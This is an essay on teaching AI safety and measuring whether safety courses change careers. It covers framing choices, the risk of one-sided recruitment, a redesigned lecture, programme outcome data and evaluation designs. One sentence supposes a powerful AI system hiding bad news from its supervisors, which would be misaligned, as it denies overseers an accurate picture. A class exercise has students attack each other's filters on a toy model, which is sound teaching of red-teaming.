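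The catastrophic framing does give students a reason to choose safety. Even a small chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction would justify much more research. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome that bad at 5%. Among Field's participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. A teacher who worries mainly about catastrophe would also be less than open with students if the course presented only engineering puzzles. But students cannot test the most serious claims in class, and dramatic warnings may put off those who would respond well to evidence.

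Present harms are easier to study because they have already happened to identifiable people. *Whose Safety?* points to documented harms to Black communities in health care, hiring and speech recognition, and reports that none of the safety papers named those communities. It argues that researchers who define harm by what a model does will build tests that miss the people the model affects. Some evidence also suggests that the public responds to present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that threats to jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern than talk of extinction. However, they wanted to mobilise the public, and machine-learning students may react differently.

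A student moved by present harms might reasonably decide to work on discrimination or employment law. A charity that wanted researchers on catastrophic risk would count that as a failure, even if the student did valuable work. Organisers therefore need to decide what they want to achieve before they can say which framing works best.

Teachers can combine framings. A class could measure how often a chatbot agrees with users who are wrong, discuss what happens when such a chatbot advises someone who is ill, and then ask whether a more powerful system might hide bad news from the people supervising it. All three framings would use the same experiment, and students could judge how far to extrapolate from it.

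### Recruitment and indoctrination

Organisers who want recruits have an incentive to choose the most convincing arguments instead of the soundest, and to leave out good objections. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes a Washington Post article about elite universities in which critics said that claims about AI catastrophe "sound closer to a religion than research". Some students who spoke to Jarzemsky and colleagues similarly feared that in ethics assignments generally, teachers would impose their own values or students would side with the majority of the class.

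People who promote AI safety disagree about this too. In the discussion of Gates and Burns's results, one reader suggested introducing researchers to uncontroversial ideas first, so that they would be more receptive to arguments about existential risk months later. Another was alarmed because this technique would work as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. The first replied that drawing people's attention to a topic leaves them free to disagree, and that he would accept the same approach from someone trying to persuade him that AI was safe.

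His reply is reasonable but incomplete. Every teacher chooses topics, and nobody expects an economics course to give equal time to sociology. But a student who spends six weeks on one danger and none on any other will probably come to think that danger matters more, whatever the evidence. Students are free to disagree only if the course presents the strongest opposing arguments and does not penalise students for accepting them.

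As simple precautions, organisers can tell students who pays for the course and that it is intended to recruit them. They can assign a reading by a well-informed critic, and grade the quality of students' reasoning instead of their conclusions. The person who grades the work should not also choose whom to recommend for jobs. Organisers could also ask students, before and after the course, to write down the best argument against its main claim. If students become more worried about AI but no better at stating the case against worrying, the course has probably persuaded them more than educated them.

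Organisers may lose fewer recruits by being open than they expect. Pressure can backfire, as it seemed to in the charity discussions at Riverside, and someone recruited by a one-sided course may leave the first time a colleague raises a good objection.

### Redesigning a two-hour lecture

A machine-learning course with 60 master's students might have a single guest lecture on AI safety, in which the speaker talks for 90 minutes about a dozen risks and answers questions for another 30. The redesign below uses the same two hours of class time, split into sessions of 50, 40 and 30 minutes, and adds half an hour of reading and about six hours of project work.

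"Supported" means students taught this way did better on a relevant measure, even if they were not randomly assigned. "Plausible" means the evidence is indirect, and "untested" means there is no good evidence either way. None of the ratings for these teaching choices is based on evidence about careers.

| Stage | Choice | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before class | Read a short technical article by a machine-learning researcher | Plausible | Researchers liked such articles, but liking is not learning |
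| Week 1, 50 minutes | Role-play a decision about releasing a model | Supported | Practical courses had larger effects on judgement |
| End of week 1 | Introduce formal safety rules after the role play | Plausible | Rules helped knowledge; nobody has isolated the order |
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Build and attack a safeguard, for a grade | Plausible | Links safety to students' own technical work |
| Week 4, 40 minutes | Discuss the results under all three framings, with objections | Untested | No study has compared this mixture with a single framing |
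| Next semester, 30 minutes | Return to the subject in another technical course | Supported | Later modules restored interest and confidence in Toronto |
| Same session | Hold it just before students choose thesis topics | Plausible | Timing affected the choice of major at West Point |

In the role play, students learn that a model gave dangerous advice in 1 of every 200 tests and that a competitor will release a similar model on Friday. Each student first writes down what they would do. Students then work in pairs, where one argues for a delay and the other plays a manager under pressure to release, before swapping roles. After students have seen why people might break the company's rules, the last ten minutes cover what those rules require.

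The project adapts an assignment by Jarzemsky and colleagues in which students write a filter to remove all mention of dogs from a social network for cats. The harmless subject spares students from writing code that handles hate speech, but the students who reviewed the assignment still raised censorship and bias on their own. One of them suggested that classmates try to break each other's filters. In the AI safety version, each pair of students stops a small language model from mentioning dogs, then gives it to another pair to attack.

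Suppose a pair of students tests a model with 200 questions, and it mentions dogs in response to 12 (6%) before they add a safeguard and 2 (1%) afterwards. The attackers then write 50 new questions, and the model mentions dogs in response to 10 (20%). The same safeguard now has a measured failure rate 20 times higher because someone is trying to defeat it. The students repair it and explain in a page what their first test missed. The teacher should provide most of the code, because students who struggle with the programming pay less attention to its context.

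In week 4, the class discusses what the results would mean if the forbidden subject were a patient's medical records or instructions for making a weapon. Students also read a critic who considers catastrophic risks overstated, then write the best reply they can to the side they find more convincing. The following semester, they apply the same kind of attack to a system they are building for another course, and two or three supervisors describe available thesis projects.

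The redesign adds ten hours of work for the teacher or an assistant if marking takes 20 minutes for each of the 30 pairs. Students also encounter far fewer topics than they would in the lecture, so they might score lower on a broad quiz at the end than students taught with the original version. A department that can make only one change should probably replace half of the lecture with the role play, because the role play has the best evidence and needs no additional class time or marking.

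## What AI safety courses report about their participants

Several organisations that teach AI safety have looked up where their former participants now work, which evaluators of ethics courses have rarely done. But they mostly studied their own programmes, and compared participants only with themselves before they joined.

Results from introductory courses and research fellowships should be considered separately because the two admit very different people. BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants (76%). MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, is far more selective. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers (5%), according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis that appears to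 draw on MATS's own records. A fellowship this selective could have very successful alumni even if it taught them nothing.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

Applicants to the 2022 course described their experience and career plans before it began. From these answers and their CVs, BlueDot Impact estimates that 18 of the 342 people offered places (5%) were already working on AI safety. In 2024 the organisers sent out a survey and searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts. They concluded that 123 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than at the start.

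Of these 105, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, although it credits the course with all 20 in the conclusion of its account. Asking people about their plans beforehand is better than asking them to recall those plans two years later.

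Still, the 20 may have been more interested than they sound, since all of them had applied for a course on AI alignment and some had no career plans yet. Some might also have moved into the field without any course, because OpenAI released ChatGPT during those two years, in November 2022, and interest in AI and its dangers grew quickly. It would help to know how many people started with no interest, because the 20 who changed direction would be half of a group of 40 but only a tenth of a group of 200.

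The figure of 20 could also be too low. People often abandon their plans, so some of the 85 would presumably not have entered the field without the course, and would therefore count as redirected too.

The counts of 18 and 123 come from different methods, which makes the increase less certain. The organisers used applications to judge where people started, but later searched more widely for signs of safety work, and a wider search tends to find more. They also counted everyone who received an offer and had no reliable record of attendance in 2022, so the 123 could include people who never came to a session.

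Jamie Bernardi, one of the two people who ran the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because the topic already interests them, so organisers can never know which of the participants' later steps were due to the course. This is too pessimistic, because looking up the careers of the 108 applicants the organisers turned down in 2022 would give at least a rough idea.

### The cost of a changed career

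The course cost about £440 per student. If that applies to all 342 people, the total was £150,480. The cost of each career depends on which careers the course gets credit for:

| Careers credited to the course | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone working in AI safety in 2024 | 123 | £1,220 |
| The increase since the start | 105 | £1,430 |
| The 20 with no earlier interest, plus a quarter of the 85 | 41 | £3,670 |
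| The 20 with no earlier interest | 20 | £7,520 |
| Just over half of those 20 | 11 | £13,680 |

The first row is clearly wrong, because 18 of the people it attributes to the course were in the field before the course began. The third row is an invented case in which a quarter of those with plans would have given up. The last row is the lowest number that fits BlueDot's claim about "most" of the 20.

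A donor who divided the course's cost by the 105 would get a cost per recruit about a fifth of the figure based on the 20, and a tenth of the figure based on the 11. Even £13,680 is modest compared with the roughly $80,000 a year that charitable grants pay to support one AI safety researcher, according to an estimate by Arb Research, a research consultancy. But if all 105 people would have entered the field anyway, the course's only benefits were to help them enter it sooner or make them better at the work.

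BlueDot believes the course helped the other 85 find useful roles sooner, but it does not report how much sooner. If the course brought each of them into the field six months earlier, together they would have done 42.5 extra years of work, at about £3,540 each. If it brought them in only two weeks earlier, each extra year would have cost about £46,000.

These prices also leave out participants' time. BlueDot Impact says its 2023 courses took about five hours a week for two to three months. At 50 hours each, 342 people would have spent 17,100 hours on the course, or 855 hours (about five months of full-time work) for each of the 20 people with no earlier interest. Most participants presumably got something out of the course even if they never changed careers, so not all of this time should be counted as spent on recruitment.

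The cost per student has probably changed since 2022. BlueDot has automated most of its administration, which used to take one employee three months per course, but it now advertises. For a course in 2024, LinkedIn adverts cost about £228 per applicant accepted through them.

### BlueDot's later courses

BlueDot's review of 2023 counted more than 2,000 graduates since 2022 and quoted some of them, but gave no figures on their careers. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) explains that BlueDot wants more people to have a positive impact on important problems, but that this impact is slow to appear and very difficult to measure, so the organisers use proxies such as attendance and project submissions.

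In the June 2024 course, 67% of participants attended the eighth session. Half submitted a final project, up from 36% in the course that began in March. Judges rated 56% of the projects as high-quality, up from 42%, but BlueDot recruited judges differently for the two courses, so the June judges may simply have been more generous.

Jones thought participants picked up knowledge very well, but the course did an "okay, but not excellent" job on motivation and skills. Some participants did not grasp how serious catastrophic risks could be, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot wanted them to work on. This is only the organisers' impression, but research-integrity courses have also improved knowledge more reliably than attitudes.

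BlueDot Impact now reports on its website that 25% of graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. It does not define an impactful role or explain how it calculated the figure. The figure is also hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other claims. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be at least 2,500 people, but BlueDot says elsewhere that hundreds of its alumni work on making AI go well, and that a few thousand people do such work worldwide.

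The 25% may cover only recent graduates or survey respondents, or it may include many jobs outside AI safety. It is also unclear how many of these people had such a job before the course. The 2022 figures are therefore more informative than the newer one, even though BlueDot has since trained many more people and believes its courses are now much better.

### School workshops and university courses

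*AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* measured pupils' interest in careers before and after teaching, but only on a single day. The pupils, aged 12 to 17, learned how AI works and discussed its ethics. They then had either two lessons on safety and misinformation or one on careers, depending on their school's timetable. The researchers analysed 205 questionnaires from before the workshops and 163 from afterwards.

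After a day of workshops, pupils rated their own knowledge of AI much higher, by very roughly one standard deviation. Their interest in an AI career rose by about 0.4 standard deviations, and in computer science and engineering careers by less. Their views on whether AI would be good for society hardly changed. The researchers consider the career effects small and doubt that one day could do much to change long-term plans.

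Even the immediate rise in career interest is uncertain. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not match each pupil's answers before and after. If the least interested pupils skipped the second survey, average interest would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. Pupils who did become interested in AI careers may have wanted to build products without considering safety. The researchers did not follow up with the pupils later.

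Some universities now teach AI safety from shared materials. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, counts about 150 university students a year using its online textbook. About 100 of them are at the École normale supérieure in Paris and ENS Paris-Saclay, and most of the others are at the University of British Columbia. These figures don't show whether any of these students change career. Many universities already survey graduates about their jobs, so a department could easily add a question about safety work.

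### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is more demanding than an introductory course. Participants form teams and spend several weeks on a research project with a mentor. The organisers commissioned an outside evaluation, Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, although Arb's directors had attended the camp.

Arb looked up the publications of 101 participants from three past camps so that it would not rely only on people who answer surveys. Twenty-one had no AI publications before the camp but had some afterwards, not counting work that grew out of their camp project. Arb then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction after attending.

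Arb also surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of about 249 replied. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had given them a nudge but that they were already heading that way. The share of participants whose careers the camp changed therefore depends heavily on who counts:

| Who counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Everyone who published on AI for the first time after the camp | 20.8% |
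| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 16.7% |
| First-time authors without earlier research experience | 7.9% |
| The same pivotal cases, assuming there were none among people who did not reply | 1.6% |

Arb Research's best estimate was 5–10%. This range reflects a judgement about which evidence to trust, and the real uncertainty is wider. Even if Arb classified all 101 people correctly, 8 cases would be compatible with a long-run rate of about 4% to 15%.

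The count of 8 could also misrepresent the camp's effect. Arb points out that participants were already interested in AI safety, so some of the 8 may not have needed the camp. But Arb also excluded anyone with experience in AI research, and so would have missed a machine-learning researcher who switched to safety because of the camp, which many organisers would consider a great success.

Sam Holton, who wrote the assessment with Misha Yagudin, had expected almost everyone to be on the way into AI safety already, but he found several clear exceptions. His expectation makes the finding somewhat more credible, because an evaluator who expects no effect has less reason to read too much into ambiguous careers.

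The camp's organisers proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, which Arb assumed would fund about 100 participants. Arb estimates a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, but its own figures can be combined to give anything from $6,000 to $60,000. At the 1.6% rate and the larger budget, the cost would be almost $190,000 per new researcher. These figures aren't directly comparable with BlueDot's, because Arb looked for publications and BlueDot looked for jobs. Someone who manages a safety laboratory's finances, for example, could count for BlueDot but not for Arb.

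### MATS

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up 78% of those who replied, but the share of all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the about 85 who did not reply worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did. The real figure is probably somewhere in the middle, but even 36% would be high for most kinds of training.

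Most of the alumni who replied had also published alignment research, although a post on the online forum LessWrong counted. In a later follow-up, MATS found that 75% of scholars in its four-month extension in 2024 had published results in some form. Those scholars had already completed a selective programme and then had four more months for research, so this result doesn't indicate what a six-week reading group could achieve.

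The 2024 survey also asked alumni about MATS's influence, and 78% of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. Combining those two answers makes the result look stronger than it is, because "possibly" could refer to even a small chance. The question was also about a publication, so someone who would have written a different safety paper without MATS could truthfully have answered "probably".

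Thirty percent of respondents said they would have joined MATS without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People this committed might well have gone into safety research anyway. But they may still need a mentor and colleagues, which applicants who did not get in would have had to find elsewhere. In the survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same about their peers.

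A few alumni reported drawbacks. One felt out of place in the AI safety community afterwards and became less involved. Another would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, but was unsure whether doing so was a good thing. Any count of redirected people would include this second person, so such counts are a poor measure of whether people are doing the right work.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025, and 123 replied. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process includes results for 106 of them. Its text puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more, but its table gives at least 83% for every cohort. Neither figure is reliable enough to replace the earlier ones. The author recommends treating the survey results as an upper bound, because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

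Different programmes can also take credit for the same person. In 2026, ML4Good, which runs nine-day AI safety bootcamps, looked for applicants who had already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and wanted to move faster towards a fellowship or job. If someone takes a BlueDot course, attends an ML4Good bootcamp, completes a MATS fellowship and then joins a safety laboratory, all three organisations can report that job as a success. A funder who added up their results would count the same researcher three times.

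### Missing comparison groups

In 2026 an independent evaluation specialist audited what 17 AI safety programmes had published about their results. The programmes included BlueDot, AI Safety Camp and MATS, but most were research fellowships.

| What the programme had published | Programmes (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its career claims | 2 |
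| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| Measures of success chosen before the participants started | 0 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

Some of the most impressive figures came from documents meant to persuade. LASR Labs, a research programme, stated in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship gave a figure of 70% (58 of 83 people) in an appeal for donations. Even if both figures are accurate, selective admission could account for much of them. The auditor therefore proposed comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out.

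Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, even if many of them would have entered the field eventually. He believes very powerful AI may be only a few years away. If he is right, bringing in an excellent researcher a year early could be worth more than recruiting a weaker one who would never otherwise have joined.

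This is a reasonable goal, but MATS would need a comparison group to know whether fellows enter the field a year earlier than they otherwise would have. It could estimate this by checking when similar applicants who did not get in found their first safety job. Its own survey offers only modest support for this, since 10% of respondents reported that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. Faster entry may also add little to the field if an employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

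Kidd also argued that the strongest applicants would not come to MATS if they had a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation. This suggests that MATS was their best option at the time, but it does not show how long they would have had to wait for a better one.

There may be unpublished evidence that the audit could not include. Kidd said Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had not published them. He expected it had done the same for other programmes it funds. These investigations may have helped Coefficient Giving decide what to fund, but applicants and smaller donors cannot check them.

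The audit prompted ML4Good, which was not one of the 17, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. ML4Good chose its measures of success before surveying its alumni. It also published the survey's response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply, and the full cost of each outcome. The assessment has no comparison group, but the organisers aim to include one for their next cohort.

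## How to test whether a course changes careers

ML4Good plans to add a comparison group. A simple comparison with applicants rejected for weak applications would suffer from selection bias, because they were probably less likely to enter AI safety anyway. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing participants by lottery, introducing a course at different times in different places, or comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected.

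### A lottery among qualified applicants

In a lottery, organisers turn down unsuitable applicants and draw lots among the rest. Later they compare the careers of everyone who won a place with those of everyone who lost. Winners who never attend must stay in the winning group, because without them the remaining winners would probably be keener on the subject than the losers. The comparison measures the effect of being offered a place, which is usually smaller than the effect of attending.

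Lotteries can work even for selective programmes with distant goals. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, studied three programmes run by an elite American technical institution. In each year from 2014 to 2016, high-achieving school students were randomly assigned to one of the programmes or to a control group. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* gives the sample as 2,084 students. Cohodes and colleagues report that the most intensive programme raised the share who earned a science or engineering degree within four years by 33%. The researchers had to wait about five years after the programme to observe this, and the result still doesn't show which careers the students chose.

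Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work that benefits animals, ran a trial of a course much more like an AI safety course. It randomly invited 161 of 321 applicants to take its nine-week introductory online course. Six months after applying, the invited group reported more changes to their career plans than the control group, including the equivalent of one extra person in ten making a substantial change to their long-term plans. The two groups' attitudes hardly differed. However, more of the control group did not answer the follow-up survey. Another organisation reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

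### How many people a test needs

The trial was also too small to give a clear answer about jobs. To see why, let *p*₀ be the share of people who would enter the field without the course and *p*₁ the share who would enter with it. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Each group then needs about:

7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

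The number 7.85 comes from the two standards. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 196 people per group. Smaller differences and rarer outcomes need many more people:

| Enter without the course | Enter with the course | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 3.5% | 7% | about 630 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
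| 0.5% | 1% | about 4,670 |

The third row describes a case similar to the animal advocacy course. In an announcement of its 2022 course, Animal Advocacy Careers estimated that about 7% of earlier participants had started a new paid role in the field within six months. If half of those people would have done so anyway, the course doubled the rate. A trial with 160 people in each group would have about a 30% chance of detecting that doubling.

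People who accept a place and then drop out make the problem worse. Of the 161 people invited to that course, 120 completed at least a tenth of it and 42 completed all of it. Suppose a course raises entry from 10% to 20% among those who attend, but a quarter of those offered a place never attend. The rate among everyone offered a place is then only 17.5%, and the evaluator needs about 330 people per group instead of 200.

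### Waiting lists

Organisers who do not want to turn anyone away can draw lots to decide who takes the course now and who takes it later. They should not admit people in order of application, because keen people tend to apply early.

When the second group takes the course later, it shows what happens without the course only until it starts. Suppose 20% of people enter the field within 18 months of taking the course, compared with 10% of those who never take it, and the second group starts six months after the first. Two years after the first group started, both groups will have reached about 20%, so an evaluator who checked then would find no difference even though the course had doubled the rate of entry.

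When students on a waiting list serve as the control group, they have to wait until the outcome has had time to appear, and few will wait 18 months for a reading group. Some who do may postpone other ways into the field, which would make the course look better than it is. Waiting lists are more useful for early outcomes, such as whether a student has applied for a research placement.

### Sections and departments

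A department can randomly choose which parallel sections of a compulsory course get a safety or ethics module. Comparing the sections gives the average effect on all students, including those with no interest in the subject.

Careers are a difficult outcome for this design, because 25 classmates with the same teacher provide less information than 25 unconnected people. Schochet (2008), in *Statistical Power for Random Assignment Evaluations of Education Programs*, examines how many schools an experiment needs when researchers assign whole schools or classrooms instead of individual pupils. The required sample grows by a factor of:

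1 + (students per section − 1) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes of classmates are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' outcomes) to 1 (identical). With 25 students per section and a *ρ* of 0.02, the factor is 1.48. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would then require about 1,690 students, or 68 sections, per group. A department with ten sections per group could learn whether the module improved test scores, but it would expect only about five students in the untaught group to enter the field.

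Students may also share what they learned with friends in other sections. Mumford warns that training can spread this way and suggests adding more control groups. A section at another campus could serve as one.

A university can instead introduce a course in different departments in different years and compare how students' career choices change. Suppose the share of students entering AI safety rises from 1% to 3% in a department that introduces the course, and from 1% to 2.5% in one that hasn't yet. The estimated effect is half a percentage point, because the share rose by 1.5 points in the department without the course.

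This calculation assumes that both departments would have changed equally without the course. But the release of ChatGPT might have increased interest in AI safety more among computer scientists than among mathematicians, and departments that volunteer to go first may already have keener students. Drawing lots for the order helps only if there are many departments. Analysts should also compare each department only with those that have not yet started the course. If the course's effect grows as teachers gain experience, departments that started earlier will still be improving, and comparing newcomers with them will understate the newcomers' gains.

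In *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) studied a 2023 conference in Australia for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They surveyed attendees and non-attendees, surveyed them again six months later, and found unequal changes in the two groups. About 42% of each group dropped out, leaving 78 people who answered both times.

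The two groups were very different from the start. Attendees had an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had applied for jobs at its organisations much more recently. Donations fell by A$1,263 among non-attendees and rose slightly among attendees. This is more likely to be because some large donors in the comparison group gave once a year, in June, than because the conference kept donations up. The first survey covered a six-month period that included June, and the second did not.

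None of the other measures changed significantly more in one group than in the other. Fodor and Tidmarsh conclude that the conference probably had no large effect on most people. But one commenter calculated that a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. One person in five moving up one point would produce a difference of that size. The study would have needed about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

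### Regression discontinuity

Many courses already score their applicants and admit those above a cutoff. The specialist who audited the 17 AI safety programmes proposed using these scores in a regression discontinuity design. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, which evaluators could check on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings. They could start with past applicants, so no programme would have to change how it admits people. Programmes would still need a legal basis for using the scores in research.

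Suppose a programme scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. An evaluator would then:

1. Collect the scores of everyone who applied, including those the programme rejected.
2. Find out who was working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision.
3. Keep only applicants with scores fairly close to 70, such as 60 to 80.
4. Draw a line through the results of rejected applicants and another through those of admitted applicants.
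5. Extend both lines to a score of 70 and measure the gap between them.

The results might look like this:

| Score | Admitted? | Working on AI safety after eighteen months |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 65 | No | 14% |
| 65 to 70 | No | 18% |
| 70 to 75 | Yes | 32% |
| 75 to 80 | Yes | 36% |

On each side of the cutoff, the share rises by 4 percentage points per band because stronger applicants are more likely to find work. The midpoints of the two central bands are each half a band from the cutoff score of 70. Extending the trends to that score gives 20% from below and 30% from above, so the estimated effect is 10 percentage points.

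Comparing all the admitted applicants in the table with all the rejected ones would give a difference of 18 points, assuming equal numbers in each band. A near-miss comparison, which uses only the two central bands, would give 14. Evaluators can improve the near-miss comparison by matching people on their earlier publications, degree and stated career plans, but they cannot match on enthusiasm that nobody recorded. This method is much better than having no comparison group, and a small programme may have no alternative, but it will probably still overstate the programme's effect.

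The discontinuity design relies on nothing else changing abruptly at the cutoff. If staff raise the scores of applicants they favour to get them in, unusually many people will score 70 or 71 and few will score 68 or 69. Evaluators should check for this pattern, and for sudden jumps in applicants' earlier experience at the cutoff. If the score influences admission but doesn't fully determine it, they can divide the jump in career outcomes by the jump in attendance, much as the Dutch entrepreneurship study did with distance from home.

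### Grants for young scientists

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this approach on a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a doctorate. The funder ranked the applicants and gave grants to everyone above a strict line. The researchers compared the winners ranked one or two places above the line with the applicants ranked one or two places below it:

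| Later outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, larger grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Elsewhere in the list, applicants in neighbouring ranks had similar chances of winning the later grant. The large difference appeared only at the line, so a gradual difference in ability is unlikely to explain it.

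Some of the gap arose because people who had missed the first grant stopped applying. Among those who did apply for the later grant, a quarter won it (10 ÷ 40). If they had applied at the same rate as the first-grant winners, 59%, and still won a quarter of the time, about 15% would have won the later grant. The difference in applications therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 16 points. Bol and colleagues found no sign that the first grant had increased winners' publications or citations.

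Rejection from an AI safety course might discourage people in the same way. Comparing accepted and rejected applicants would then overstate the benefit of running the course, because part of the gap would come from harm to those rejected. Lotteries have this problem too, although losing a draw may hurt less than being judged not good enough. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would cost a course organiser nothing.

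The Dutch result may also be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20% of those who had received an early grant later won another, compared with 18% of those who had not. Most of these programmes had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one.

They also identified a problem with studying only the people who stay in a field. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that researchers who had narrowly missed a grant from the US National Institutes of Health went on to outperform narrow winners, which might suggest that failure made them stronger. Traag and colleagues think a likelier explanation is that unsuccessful applicants tend to try again only if their work is going well. Similarly, an AI safety programme that compared its alumni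 only with rejected applicants who had entered the field anyway would be comparing them with an unusually determined group.

### Why small programmes need to pool their data

A discontinuity design needs far more people than a lottery. In a lottery, applicants' scores are unrelated to who gets a place, but near a cutoff the two are closely linked, so it is hard to separate the effect of the programme from that of being a stronger applicant. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, they account for 75% of the variation in who gets in. Only the remaining 25% helps to identify the programme's effect, so the evaluator needs four times as many people (1 ÷ 0.25).

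Education researchers have reached similar figures. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations*, published by IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, concludes that these designs typically need three to four times the sample of an experiment. In one example, a discontinuity study would need 45 schools where an experiment would need 16.

Those figures assume that the evaluator can use everyone's results. But people far from the cutoff can distort the lines, so analysts leave them out. In education studies, this typically means discarding about half the sample, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. Using data from four such studies, Deke and Dragoset estimated in *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* that a discontinuity design needs 9 to 17 times as many people as an experiment.

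A lottery needs about 400 people in total to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. At Deke and Dragoset's rates, a discontinuity study would need 3,600 to 6,800. BlueDot's 2022 course had 450 applicants. MATS had about 2,200 for its summer 2026 programme, but most of them were probably far from the cutoff. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) argues that the total number of people is a poor measure of such a study's size and proposes one that accounts for how many are close to the cutoff.

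Even professional researchers often run studies that are unlikely to detect small effects. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses from political science and found that only 22% had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Evaluators should therefore work out the smallest effect they could detect before they start tracing people. The review *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains how to do this and warns against calculating a study's power afterwards from the effect it found.

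Small programmes can pool their data by measuring how far each applicant was from the programme's own cutoff. Ranks are safer than raw scores because one panel may give a 70 to an applicant whom another would give an 80. Even with pooling, a simple near-miss comparison would need 20 admission rounds to reach 200 people per group, if each round supplied ten people just above the cutoff and ten just below. Fitting lines on both sides of the cutoff would require four times as many rounds, or 80.

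Pooling gives an average across programmes, so an ineffective programme could go unnoticed alongside a good one. Programmes would also have to share applicants' names to check whether people rejected by one had joined another. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* lists what scientists do after failing to win a fellowship, including working on a mentor's grant, applying to other funders and trying again. If most applicants who narrowly miss a place find a similar programme elsewhere, a study will measure only the advantage of one programme over the alternatives.

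### Defining a changed career

Organisers need to decide what counts as success before the course starts, or they may be tempted to pick whichever result looks best. Each of the obvious outcomes leaves something out:

| Outcome | Possible rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis topic | The abstract states an aim of preventing harm from AI | Excludes people who leave university |
| Papers | At least one new safety paper at a listed conference or journal | Misses unpublished work inside companies |
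| Grants | A new grant for safety research | Misses researchers on a salary |
| Employer | A job at an organisation on a list fixed in advance | Counts everyone there, whatever they do |
| Role within a laboratory | At least half of working time spent on safety | Public profiles may be too vague |

Judging graduates by employer and by role can lead to opposite conclusions. A graduate who joins a large AI company to make its models faster would count as a success by employer but not by role. For most AI safety courses, role is probably the better main outcome, with employer as a fallback when a graduate's profile doesn't make their role clear.

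The choice of outcome measure can determine whether a program appears to work. In a study of early-career medical research awards in Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, winners later brought in more research income than unsuccessful applicants but did not differ from them overall on other academic measures. An evaluator would have judged the awards a success by looking only at income, but not by looking only at papers.

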